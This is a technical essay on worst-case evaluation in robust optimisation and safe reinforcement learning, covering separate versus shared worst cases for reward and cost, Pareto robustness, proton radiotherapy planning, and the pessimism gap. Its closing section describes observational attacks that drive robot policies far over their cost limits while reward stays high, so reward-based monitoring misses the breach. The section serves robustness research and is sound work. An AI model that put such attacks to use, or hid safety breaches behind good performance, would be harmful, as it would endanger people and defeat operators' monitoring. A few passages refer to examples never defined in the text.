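Gorissen and colleagues use a small problem to show that "optimising for the worst case" is too vague. A planner wants to make *y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub> as large as possible, subject to *a*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1 and *a*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1, where (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) can be any point in a disc of radius 1. A planner who must choose *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> before seeing the point has to allow for both *a*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = 1, although they cannot occur together, and gets a total of 2. A planner who sees the point first gets at least 2√2, or about 2.83, with the worst case where *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are both about 0.71.

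Judging the two scores in different worlds is still valid for a finished policy, even one that reacts to its world. The robot may slow down whenever its wheels slip, but once that rule is fixed, it has one reward and one cost on each surface, so the argument about "for all" and "and" applies as before. The pump with the rule *y* = *w* also passes both tests, because it satisfies *y* ≥ *w* and *y* ≤ *w* for every *w*. It would fail only if the evaluator required it to handle two different values of *w* in the same run. This never happens in the standard robust constrained problem, because each of its two searches runs the whole policy in a single world.

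Rectangular sets introduce fictitious worlds in a different way. For example, they can include a world where only one of the two junctions is wet. If the junctions are always wet or dry together, a robot that skids at the first should slow down for the second. In the rectangular set, however, a skid at the first junction gives no information about the second. Kitamura and colleagues note that policies that depend on more than the current state can perform better in general robust MDPs, although their own analysis excludes such policies. The evaluator can therefore be too pessimistic even about a policy that reacts well. The cause is the choice of set, since two searches over the real set would still be exact.

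### Wasted performance away from the worst case

A worst-case guarantee can be correct and still lead to a poor choice. The robot's usual driving rule earns 9.9 on dry pavement and 6.9 on the surface where it earns least. Suppose a second rule has the same costs but earns 6.9 on every surface. A method that compares only the lowest rewards may return either rule, even though the usual one earns more on dry pavement.

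Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, raised this objection to robust optimisation as a whole. They call a decision Pareto robustly optimal if it has the best possible worst case and no other decision does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The second driving rule is not Pareto robustly optimal.

Their repair adds a second optimisation. The first finds the best worst-case value as usual. The second optimises performance in a world inside the uncertainty set, such as the nominal world, while requiring that the worst case get no worse. This keeps the worst-case guarantee, and in linear problems the second optimisation is about as hard as the first.

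The world has to be inside the set, not on its edge. In a linear problem, the difference in performance between two decisions changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the set. Suppose one decision is never worse than the other and is better somewhere. If the two tied at an interior point, moving from that point directly away from the place where the first is better would make the first worse, which contradicts the assumption. A dominated decision therefore always performs worse at an interior point, though it might tie on the edge.

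A worked example by Gorissen and colleagues illustrates what such a step can recover. They divided the range of one uncertain number into four intervals and let two of the three decisions differ between intervals. The usual method gave an overall worst-case value of 31, and the worst values in the four intervals averaged 32. Re-optimising left the overall worst case at 31 but raised that average to about 46.

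In *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces*, Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues (2021) extended the idea from linear programs to semidefinite ones, where the unknowns can form a matrix, and proved that the repair remains computationally feasible. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends it to problems that are nonlinear in the decision but linear in the uncertain data.

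The 2014 repair is not enough when some decisions are made after new information arrives. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues show this in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020), using a simplified course of radiotherapy. Two parts of a tumour each need a dose between 50 and 60, but the doctors learn the exact figures only halfway through treatment. They give one dose before that point and one after, each between 20 and 40, and both parts receive the same amount. Healthy tissue receives a fixed fraction of the total, so lower totals are better.

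| Doses the two parts need | 25 first, then as needed | 35 first, then as needed | 35 first, then 25 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

All three plans give a total of 60 in the worst case. Under the 2014 definition, any first dose from 20 to 40 is acceptable, because among plans fixed in advance, every worst-case optimum gives 60 in every world, so none beats another. But the second dose cannot be below 20, so a first dose of 35 commits the doctors to at least 55, even if the tumour turns out to need only 50. With a first dose of 30 or less, they never have to give more than the tumour needs. The first dose matters more because the doctors can recalculate the second when the measurements arrive.

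### Worst-case safety with ordinary performance

In the repair, the nominal world only breaks ties. Engineers often give it a bigger role, measuring performance there alone and keeping the worst case for safety:

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi, w_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{w \in W} C(\pi, w) \le \beta$$

Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the nominal world. This is one of the splits that Mankowitz and colleagues use.

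A city that caps collisions wants the cap to hold on wet days too, because safe trips in dry weather do nothing for a pedestrian hit in the rain. But the operator can make up for lost deliveries on other days. If 95 trips in 100 are on dry pavement and 5 on loose gravel, the average reward is 9.75, close to the nominal 9.9 and far from the worst case of 6.9. Protecting the worst-case reward can also lower the reward on most trips, since wheels that grip better on gravel may be slower on pavement. If this is right, the operator should demand safety everywhere and accept a poor reward on gravel.

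The weak point is the claim that lost performance averages out. This is plausible for a company with many robots and many ordinary days, but not for someone who buys a device for emergencies.

*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) applies the split to model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of inputs, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the resulting state. A learned model, updated from data, predicts each candidate plan's performance, and a simple linear model with a known error bound determines whether the plan is safe. In terms of split sets, the reward comes from the learned model alone, while the safety check covers every system within the error bound.

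The safety check tightens the limits to allow for the model's errors. Suppose a vehicle must stay within 10 metres of a line, the simple model can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres at each step, and a feedback rule halves any deviation from the plan at each step. The vehicle can be 0.5 metres off the plan after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, but never a full metre. The plan must therefore stay within 9.5, 9.25 and 9.125 metres of the line at those steps. It must also end in a region where the feedback rule can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely, for any errors of up to 0.5 metres per step.

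Aswani and colleagues proved that a controller with one safe plan will always have another at the next step, because it can drop the first step of the old plan and add a step of the feedback rule at the end. As long as the error bound is correct, the vehicle never leaves its limits, however poor the learned model is. If the learned model converges to the truth, the controller's choices converge to those of a controller that predicts performance with the true model. They tested the method on three experimental systems, including a small four-rotor helicopter, and on a simulated jet engine compressor.

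The paper gives two reasons for not basing the safety limits on the learned model too. First, a controller that relies on a learned model can perform arbitrarily badly if the model is even slightly wrong. Second, putting a worst-case bound around the learned model would make the limits stricter. If the simple model can be off by up to 0.5 metres and the learned correction can be up to 0.3 metres in any direction, the learned model can be off by as much as 0.8 metres.

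Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, separate the two jobs further. Their safety check takes an input from any learned controller and changes it as little as necessary. An input passes if some backup plan would still bring the system to a safe region.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A system that learns as it operates can judge performance in a world more favorable than the nominal one, where untried actions earn more reward than its data suggest. This is a standard way to explore. If the assumption is wrong, the system loses some reward, collects data and corrects itself. But the same optimism about safety could cause the accident that the safety limit is meant to prevent.

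*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) builds an algorithm on this asymmetry. In each round, the algorithm estimates reward optimistically and cost pessimistically, then runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) first enlarges the region it can certify as safe, then looks for reward inside it. *DOPE* (2021) defines a safe policy by its expected cost under the true transition probabilities, so the worst case over all plausible worlds matters only while the true world is unknown.

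A more recent method, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), starts with a policy already known to be safe. It explores while tracking the cost so far, and hands over to the safe policy before that cost plus a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would add exceeds the budget. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, it can keep exploring while the estimate is 3.5 but must hand over before the estimate reaches 4. It gets an upper bound by adding a penalty to the cost, which takes less computation than searching for the worst plausible world. It plans optimistically in simulation.

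*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate exploration policy that is optimistic about both scores. For cost, it uses a low estimate of the average over the worst share of runs. This policy only collects data, so the approach suits a simulator, where a collision harms nobody. The argument for pessimism about cost is much stronger on a real pavement.

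A pessimistic system also needs a safe policy to start from. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes that the system begins with a policy strictly within the limit and knows that policy's expected cost. Without such a policy, the system would have difficulty respecting the limit at first, because it would know nothing about the environment. The 2021 algorithm runs only its starting policy, and so is no more useful than that policy, until its estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the actual cost and the limit. If the limit is 10 and the policy's actual cost is 6, the estimate must fall below 8.

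The main objection is that usefulness may vanish exactly where safety is needed. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes its method as guaranteed safe but potentially sub-optimal. In one of its grid-world experiments, the strictest safety setting kept the system from moving east, where the exploration bonuses were much higher. In Aswani and colleagues' controller, the region where a plan has to end can be empty, and then the controller cannot certify any plan.

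A split report can hide this loss. Suppose the robot detects water and stays parked until the surface dries. It no longer collides with anything on wet gravel or wet tiles, so its highest cost drops from 0.83 to 0.09, and its nominal reward is still 9.9. The evaluator reports (9.9, 0.09) even though the robot gets no reward in the rain. This may well be the right design for a robot that delivers takeaways, since customers can wait or cook. But if the robot carries medicine during floods, its purpose is to work on wet days. The evaluator could also set a minimum reward for wet surfaces, but that would bring back the worst-case test of performance that the split was meant to avoid.

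## What separate worst cases over-protect

Two separate searches suit a customer who wants a floor for reward and a ceiling for cost, but they mislead an operator who lets extra deliveries make up for extra damage. At a trade-off weight of λ = 2, the robot's lowest combined score is 6.0, on wet gravel. An operator working from the data sheet would subtract twice the highest cost from the lowest reward and get 6.9 − 2 × 0.83, or about 5.2. The robot never scores that low on any surface, so an operator who needs 5.5 to break even would reject it by mistake.

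### The pessimism gap

The difference between the two figures is the pessimism gap. For a fixed policy, which the formulas below leave out, it is

$$G = \min_{w \in W}\big[R(w) - \lambda\, C(w)\big] - \Big[\min_{w \in W} R(w) - \lambda \max_{w \in W} C(w)\Big]$$

For the robot at λ = 2, *G* is about 0.8.

Write *R*<sub>min</sub> for the lowest reward in the set and *C*<sub>max</sub> for the highest cost. Both are constants, so they can move inside the first minimum:

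$$G = \min_{w \in W}\Big[\big(R(w) - R_{\min}\big) + \lambda\,\big(C_{\max} - C(w)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the amount by which the reward in world *w* exceeds its worst value, and the second does the same for cost. Neither can be negative, so *G* cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when both terms are zero in some world, which means that this one world has the lowest reward and the highest cost. (The proof assumes that λ is positive and that some world attains each extreme, as is always true of a finite set.)

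The same formula gives an upper limit on *G*. After two separate searches, the evaluator already knows a world *w*<sub>R</sub> with the lowest reward and a world *w*<sub>C</sub> with the highest cost. The first term is zero in *w*<sub>R</sub> and the second is zero in *w*<sub>C</sub>. Since *G* is the minimum over all worlds, it cannot exceed the total in either of these two:

$$G \le \min\Big\{\,R(w_C) - R_{\min},\ \ \lambda\,\big[C_{\max} - C(w_R)\big]\Big\}$$

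Bounding the gap takes only two more measurements: the reward in the world that is worst for cost, and the cost in the world that is worst for reward. For the robot, these are a reward of 9.2 on wet tiles and a cost of 0.06 on loose gravel. The two limits are 9.2 − 6.9 = 2.3 and 2 × (0.83 − 0.06) ≈ 1.5, so the gap is at most about 1.5.

The true gap is only 0.8 because wet gravel is nearly the worst surface for reward and fairly bad for cost. If the robot met only loose gravel and wet tiles, the gap would be exactly 1.5, the limit given by the cross-readings. The gap also equals the limit for the machine that works or undergoes checks. With *x* = 8/9, that gap is 0.3 times the smaller of λ and 1.

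An evaluator who is unsure of λ can still use the first limit, *R*(*w*<sub>C</sub>) − *R*<sub>min</sub>, because it does not depend on λ. The gap never shrinks as λ rises, but it cannot exceed this limit. For the robot, the gap stops growing at 2.3, once λ is above about 6.8.

### A better policy with a lower score

If every policy had the same gap, separate scoring would still rank policies correctly, only on a lower scale. But gaps differ, and a policy that is better in every world can end up with the lower score. Here is an example with two policies, two worlds and λ = 1:

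| | World 1 | World 2 | Lowest combined score | Separate worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | reward 10, cost 6 | reward 4, cost 0 | 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Policy B | reward 3, cost 1 | reward 3, cost 1 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

Policy A has a net benefit of 4 in both worlds and policy B has a net benefit of 2, but scoring safety and performance under separate worst cases puts B ahead by 4 points. Caution is not a reason to choose B, because B does worse in both worlds.

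The reversal occurs for any weight λ between 0.2 and 1.4. A has the higher net benefit in both worlds when λ is below 1.4, and B ranks higher under separate scoring when λ is above 0.2. This assumes that the scores can be traded against each other. If the law forbids a cost above 5, policy A breaks it in world 1 and B is the right choice.

A's gap is 6 and B's is 0. A's cost is high only in the world where its reward is also high, so the reward offsets the cost. Separate scoring doesn't account for this, so it favours policies whose scores hardly change between worlds.

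An evaluator who has ranked policies this way can work out the most that the choice could have lost. Choosing B over A can lower the worst-case net benefit by at most A's gap, which is 6 in this example; the actual loss is 2. The limit holds because B's lowest combined score is at least B's separate score, and B's separate score is at least A's. A's separate score, in turn, equals A's lowest combined score minus A's gap. Two cross-readings for each rejected policy are enough to bound its gap, and if all those bounds are small, the chosen policy is close to the best.

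### Bets that offset each other

The inequality *G* ≥ 0 also appears in Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability. In this theory, a gamble is a payoff that depends on an unknown fact, and its lower prevision is the highest price a person would pay for it (*Exchangeable lower previsions*, 2009). These prices must be superadditive, meaning the price for two gambles together must be at least the sum of their separate prices.

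de Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, describe such prices as the lowest expected payoff over a set of probability distributions. Let the first gamble pay the robot's reward *R* and the second charge the holder λ*C*, and let the set contain every distribution over the four surfaces. The lowest expected payoff is then simply the lowest payoff, and superadditivity says that

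$$\min_{w}\,[R(w) - \lambda C(w)] \ \ge\ \min_{w} R(w) + \min_{w}\,[-\lambda C(w)]$$

The robot's worst-case reward is 6.9 and its worst-case collision penalty is 1.7, so its net value is at least 5.2. The actual worst-case net value is 6.0, because no single surface produces both the lowest reward and the highest penalty.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the first urn, and no single assignment of probabilities fits that pattern. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that a person considers many possible mixes and values each bet at its lowest expected utility across those mixes. They prove that a person's preferences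 have this form exactly when the preferences meet a short list of conditions. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

That condition leaves room for hedging. Suppose the second urn may hold any mix of red and black balls. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth nothing if every ball is black, and the same bet on black is worth nothing if every ball is red. Adding these two worst cases gives zero, but a person who holds both bets is certain to get $100, so the pessimism gap is $100. A cautious person of the kind Gilboa and Schmeidler describe would look at the lowest total payoff across all possible mixes. For an operator, the total payoff is the net benefit.

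Hedging is impossible when two payoffs are comonotonic, meaning that one never rises between two states while the other falls. If every change of surface that lowered the robot's reward also raised its cost or left it unchanged, a single surface would be worst for both, and the gap would be zero. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the gap is zero whenever one surface is worst for both reward and cost, regardless of how the others are ordered.

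Comonotonicity does not always close the gap when each world is a mixture of conditions. Suppose one forecast for next month has half bad days and half good days, and another has only middling days.

| | Bad day | Middling day | Good day | Average, first forecast | Average, second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward − cost | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

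No day has a lower reward or a higher cost than a bad day, and the payoffs are comonotonic. But the second forecast is worst for reward and the first is worst for cost. Taking the worst cases separately gives a net benefit of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, although the average net benefit is 0 under both forecasts. De Cooman and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently rich collection of gambles, adding the prices of comonotonic gambles is always correct exactly when the prices satisfy a further condition, 2-monotonicity. In that case, some distribution in the set is worst for both gambles.

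Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition of independence includes a similar requirement. Two options are independent only if a single probability distribution in the set gives each its lowest expected utility, so the gap between their separate and joint worst cases is zero.

### Comparing options before choosing a weight

Planners often want to see the available options before they decide how much reward offsets a unit of cost. In multi-objective optimisation, an option is efficient if no other option does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The planner discards the other options and chooses among the efficient ones. Under uncertainty, each option has a set of possible outcomes, and there is more than one way to compare two sets.

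In 2012, Kuroiwa and Lee proposed replacing each score with its own worst case and comparing the resulting points, an approach usually called point-based robust efficiency. Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel proposed a set-based version in 2014. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (2013), Bokrantz and Fredriksson call the point-based version conservative because it protects against several scenarios happening at once.

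A third policy, D, has a reward of 5 and a cost of 5 in both worlds. The point-based version represents policy A by its lowest reward and highest cost, (4, 6), and D by (5, 5). D has the higher reward and the lower cost, so a planner using this version discards A. But for any λ between 0.2 and 5, A has a higher net benefit than D in both worlds. A planner who later settles on λ = 1 would already have discarded A, even though its net benefit is 4 in both worlds and D's is 0.

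Under the set-based version, D displaces A only if every outcome of D improves on some outcome of A. D's only outcome, (5, 5), has less reward than A's (10, 6) and more cost than A's (4, 0), so it improves on neither and A stays on the list.

When the uncertainty is objective-wise (the same condition as constraint-wise uncertainty, but applied to scores), the worst reward and the worst cost can occur together, so the two versions agree. *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) covers only this case for that reason. The point-based version is also easier to compute with, because it turns the problem into one without uncertainty. It is still used, for example in *Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023).

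Scoring options by a shared worst case with fixed weights can also miss a balanced option. One of Bokrantz and Fredriksson's examples has three scenarios and two penalties, both of which should be low. The balanced option gives (2, 4), (4, 4) and (4, 2). A lopsided option gives (3, 2.5), (3, 0) and (6, 0), and a third option is its mirror image. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced option's worst weighted total is always 4, while at least one of the lopsided options has a worst total of 3 or less. The balanced option therefore never has the best score, although it is the only one that keeps both penalties at 4 or below in every scenario. A planner who cannot accept a penalty of 6 has to set a limit on the penalties themselves.

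### Pessimism across states

A rectangular set can also be too pessimistic about reward or cost alone, because it contains worlds in which everything goes wrong in every state. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) argue in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that such worlds rarely occur in practice. They keep the list of candidates for each state but allow at most *k* states to depart from the nominal world. When *k* = 0, only the nominal world remains, and when *k* equals the number of states, the set is rectangular again.

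If the states depart from the nominal world independently, with probabilities α<sub>s</sub>, the number of departures stays below the following limit with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\sum_s \alpha_s + \frac{L}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18 \sum_s \alpha_s}{L}}\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With 100 states, a 5 percent chance of departure in each and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 11.6. A budget of 11 departures therefore covers the true world with 95 percent probability, while the rectangular set allows for departures in all 100 states.

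The budget makes the optimisation harder. If nature fixes the departing states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when the candidates for each state lie on a line between two points. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain, or if departures happen along the way and the decision maker can see them. In the second case, the remaining budget becomes part of the state, and the planner works backwards from the last step. For each action, it compares the value if nature leaves this step alone with the value if nature uses one departure now and has one fewer later.

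Mannor and colleagues tested the second version on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. On a normal day the expected number of customers is 10, but on a rush day 20 arrive at once. Planning with a suitable budget of rush days, such as the expected number, did about as well as planning with the true probability of a rush. Planning for no rushes or for one every day did worse.

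Other links between states are harder to handle. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that they arise naturally, such as when many transition probabilities depend on one shared parameter, but that it is generally unclear whether a state-by-state recursion can handle them. Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even if the set contains only two worlds.

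A more realistic set does not close the gap between reward and cost, and it can open one. Suppose the robot normally has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. Gravel at the first junction lowers the reward by 3, and water at the second raises the cost by 2. With λ = 1, the scores are:

| Which junctions can be bad | Lowest combined score | Separate worst cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 0 |
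| At most one | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 2 |

Ruling out the world where both junctions are bad raises the lowest combined score from 4 to 6. The separate score stays at 4 because it uses the lowest reward, which occurs when only the first junction is bad, and the highest cost, which occurs when only the second is bad.

### Tumour coverage and organ doses

The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from proton radiotherapy. Protons stop at a depth that depends on their energy, so the dose can fall off sharply at the edge of a tumour. If the patient lies a few millimetres out of place, part of the high dose misses the tumour and may land in a healthy organ. The shift that is worst for the tumour can be in a different direction from the shift that is worst for an organ.

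Fredriksson and Bokrantz (2014), in *A critical evaluation of worst case optimization methods*, compared three ways of planning for such shifts. Each plan *x* receives penalties *f*<sub>i</sub> for too little dose in the tumour or too much in an organ, with weights *v*<sub>i</sub>. In the composite method, all penalties come from the same scenario *s*, as in a shared worst case. In the objective-wise method, each penalty comes from its own worst scenario, as in separate worst cases:

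$$\text{composite: } \min_x \max_s \sum_i v_i f_i(x, s) \qquad\quad \text{objective-wise: } \min_x \sum_i v_i \max_s f_i(x, s)$$

The voxel-wise method goes further by dividing the body into small cubes, or voxels, and giving each one its own worst scenario, even within a single organ.

They planned treatments for prostate cancer with a prescribed dose of 60 gray and shifts of up to 1 cm. One set of tests used a simplified one-dimensional patient and 19 shifts, and another used a three-dimensional scan and 27 scenarios. They tried three goals in each set: equal weight on the bladder and the rectum, five times as much weight on the rectum, and a firm requirement that 90 percent of the prostate receive the full dose. With 19 shifts and separate penalties for the prostate, bladder and rectum, the objective-wise method covers 19³ = 6,859 combinations, but only 19 of them can happen.

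| Method | Doses that must come from the same scenario | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | All | Poor tumour coverage after some shifts that were easier to handle |
| Objective-wise | Those in the same penalty | Severe underdosing of the prostate after a backward shift |
| Voxel-wise | None | Too much dose to healthy tissue when a set share of the tumour must receive the full dose |

The second goal shows how the objective-wise method fails. The rectum lies behind the prostate and the bladder in front. Since the rectum matters more, a good plan keeps the dose low at the back and allows more at the front. If the beam then shifts backwards, the extra dose at the front moves into the prostate and helps cover it. The composite plan used this effect. In the objective-wise plan, the worst case for the prostate was almost always a forward shift, which moves the weak dose at the back into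 the prostate. Coverage after a backward shift therefore had almost no effect on the optimisation, and the optimiser also cut the dose at the front to spare the bladder. A backward shift then left the prostate severely underdosed, even though the method had guarded against combinations of errors that cannot happen.

When the bladder and rectum were given equal importance in the one-dimensional patient, the composite and objective-wise plans were nearly identical, because the forward and backward shifts were equally bad for the prostate. In the three-dimensional patient, which lacks that symmetry, the objective-wise plan was notably worse than the composite plan. If the goals are simple minimum and maximum doses, and a plan can meet all of them in every scenario, all three methods give the same result.

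The voxel-wise method was the most wasteful under the 90 percent requirement. Its one-dimensional plan gave the full dose to nearly 95 percent of the prostate in the worst case, and its total penalty was 21 percent higher than the composite plan's, compared with 1 percent higher for the objective-wise plan. The 90 percent requirement is a single constraint, and taking a separate worst case for each voxel splits it up, the same mistake as in the example of the two repair vans. With the first goal, the method also failed to deliver the full dose to most of a small target, even with no shift, though this problem disappeared when the target was 6 cm wide.

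The composite method gave the best worst-case totals, but it also has a serious weakness because it optimises only for the hardest scenarios. In the three-dimensional tests, some composite plans failed to maintain tumour coverage after upward or downward shifts. The voxel-wise plans handled these shifts better and had the best average over the scenarios. Breaking ties in favour of easier scenarios would not fully solve this, because improving coverage in those scenarios can raise the organ dose in the hardest one.

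Fredriksson and Bokrantz conclude that either the composite or the voxel-wise method beat the objective-wise one in every case. Their explanation of the mechanism is convincing, but they tested only one kind of cancer and only positioning errors. Their three-dimensional tests also gave all three methods the same weights, which may not express the same priorities in each method, so those results show the kind of difference to expect but not its size. Fredriksson helped introduce the composite method in 2011, although the paper openly discusses that method's faults.

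In their other paper, the pair varied the rule for combining two penalties, one for the tumour and one for healthy tissue, again for a prostate patient and 27 scenarios. They raised each penalty to a power *p*, then took the *p*-th root of the weighted average. At *p* = 1 this is the composite method. As *p* grows, the larger penalty dominates and the result approaches separate worst cases, because the largest penalty across all scenarios is the larger of the two separate maxima.

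At *p* = 1, at most one penalty was high in any scenario. At *p* = 10, both were high in some scenarios, and the only gain for the patient was a slightly lower worst value for each penalty on its own. After one shift, the *p* = 1 plan still covered the tumour, but the *p* = 10 plan did not. The *p* = 1 plan had placed a high dose at the front of the tumour, where no shift in the set could move that dose into the rectum.

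These studies are about making plans, but Liu, Beltran and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Robustness Evaluation Methods for IMPT*, looked at how clinics judge finished ones. IMPT is intensity-modulated proton therapy, which all of these studies used. They took 10 prostate plans and 10 head and neck plans and recalculated the doses for 12 scenarios, each combining a shift of 3 or 5 mm with a 3.5 percent error in how far the protons travel. They recorded the dose that at least 95 percent of each target volume received.

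The voxel-wise figure was lower than the worst figure from any real scenario by a median of 2.5 percent, with a range of 0.2 to 4.2 percent. The median difference is 1.4 gray on a prescription of 56 gray, which could be enough to fail a sound plan. Liu and colleagues warn that more conservative tumour coverage can leave healthy tissue less protected. They suggest checking each dose requirement against its worst value in the real scenarios, and using the voxel-wise map only to locate problems. This check still uses a different scenario for each requirement, which is sound because each requirement is a limit.

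The worst scenarios for two organs can differ greatly, as they did for one head and neck patient. The table gives that patient's average dose, in gray, to the constrictor (a throat muscle used in swallowing) and the right parotid (a salivary gland).

| Scenario | Constrictor | Right parotid |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 28.6 | 21.7 |
| 3 mm shift to one side | 31.1 | 18.8 |
| 3 mm shift to the other side | 28.2 | 27.8 |

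Both shifts come with the same error in how far the protons travel. The first is the worst scenario for the constrictor and lowers the dose to the parotid. The second is the worst for the parotid and slightly lowers the dose to the constrictor. A doctor who added the two separate worst cases would get 58.9 gray. If a gray matters equally in both organs, this sum overstates the worst combined dose by at most 2.9 gray, whatever the doses in the other ten scenarios. To get that limit, subtract each organ's dose in the other organ's worst scenario from its own worst dose, which gives 31.1 − 28.2 = 2.9 and 27.8 − 18.8 = 9.0, and take the smaller difference.

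## What testing in mismatched worlds leaves unprotected

An operator who adds up separate worst cases is, if anything, too cautious. The other rules can lead an evaluator to approve a policy that breaks its safety limit in a world they meant to cover.

### A breach hidden by high reward

Suppose the cost limit is 1 and a policy may meet either of two worlds:

| | Reward | Cost | Combined score at λ = 1 | Combined score at λ = 2 |
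|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| World 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An evaluator who uses a shared worst case with λ = 1 picks world 2, finds a cost of 0 there and passes the policy. The report omits the cost in world 1, which is five times the limit. World 1 becomes the worst case only when 10 − 5λ is less than 2, which requires a λ above 1.6. Using separate worst cases for performance and cost gives (2, 5), so the policy fails for any λ.

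The figure of 1.6 is the extra reward in world 1 divided by the extra cost, or 8/5. No fixed weight λ is high enough for every policy. If the reward in world 1 were 100, λ would have to exceed 19.6, so the more a policy earns by breaking the limit, the harder the breach is to find. Small breaches can be even harder to find. With the original rewards but costs of 1.1 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, λ would have to exceed 80.

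A shared worst case does put a ceiling on cost, but the ceiling moves. If *m* is the lowest combined score, then in every world

$$C(\pi, w) \le \frac{R(\pi, w) - m}{\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, *m* is 2, so this allows a cost of up to 8 in a world where the reward is 10. A safety limit is supposed to stay the same however much reward the policy gets.

Bossens and Nitanda's formula avoids the problem because it puts no upper limit on λ, but at λ = 1 the search inside their algorithm would still return world 2. Reusing the world that is worst for reward has the same weakness. It gives (2, 0) here, and in the machine example it let the checking total fall to about a third of the requirement.

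### Attacks on what a robot observes

Researchers testing robustness in reinforcement learning have mostly looked for the disturbance that lowers reward the most. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) asked whether such disturbances also make a system unsafe. At each step, their attacker can shift every measurement the robot receives by up to a small amount ε, while the robot's true position and the physics stay the same. Each way of choosing the shifts is a world, and the uncertainty set contains all of them.

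They compared an attack that minimises reward with one that maximises cost and one that maximises reward. The last can push a robot past its cost limit, even though training also aims for higher reward. Suppose the policy is already optimal, meaning that it has the highest reward of all policies within the cost limit. An attack that raises its reward makes the robot behave like some other policy with a higher reward. That other policy must exceed the limit, because no policy within the limit has a higher reward than the optimal one.

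An optimal policy usually leaves no margin below the cost limit either. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of 3, and an unsafe one has a reward of 200 and a cost of 13. A robot that picks the unsafe policy with probability 1/5, and the safe one otherwise, has an expected reward of 120 and an expected cost of exactly 5. If the designer allows this kind of mixing, the safe policy is therefore not optimal. The best policy has an expected cost equal to the limit, so any attack that raises its cost pushes it over the limit.

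A high reward also makes the attack hard to notice. Liu and colleagues point out that an operator can easily monitor speed or distance to the goal, while a collision may give no signal until it happens. Operators also tend to set alarms for poor performance, such as failing to arrive, so a car that arrives early probably won't look faulty.

The experiments used a simulated car, a drone and a legged robot called Ant. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or speeding. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region, and incurs cost for leaving that region. The cost limit was 5. Liu and colleagues trained the policies without any attack, then attacked them. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

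| Task | No attack | Minimise reward | Maximise cost | Maximise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 497, 0.0 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0.0 | 265, 0.0 | 340, 79 | 359, 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 498, 0.0 | 693, 66 | 714, 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 68, 1.2 | 186, 67 | 232, 81 |

An evaluator who tested safety in the world that is worst for reward would have passed all four policies, because their costs there were 1.2 or less. The costs were probably low because a robot that makes poor progress also stays away from the boundaries and well below the speed limit. Under the other two attacks, every policy's cost was at least 13 times the cost limit, while its reward hardly fell or even rose.

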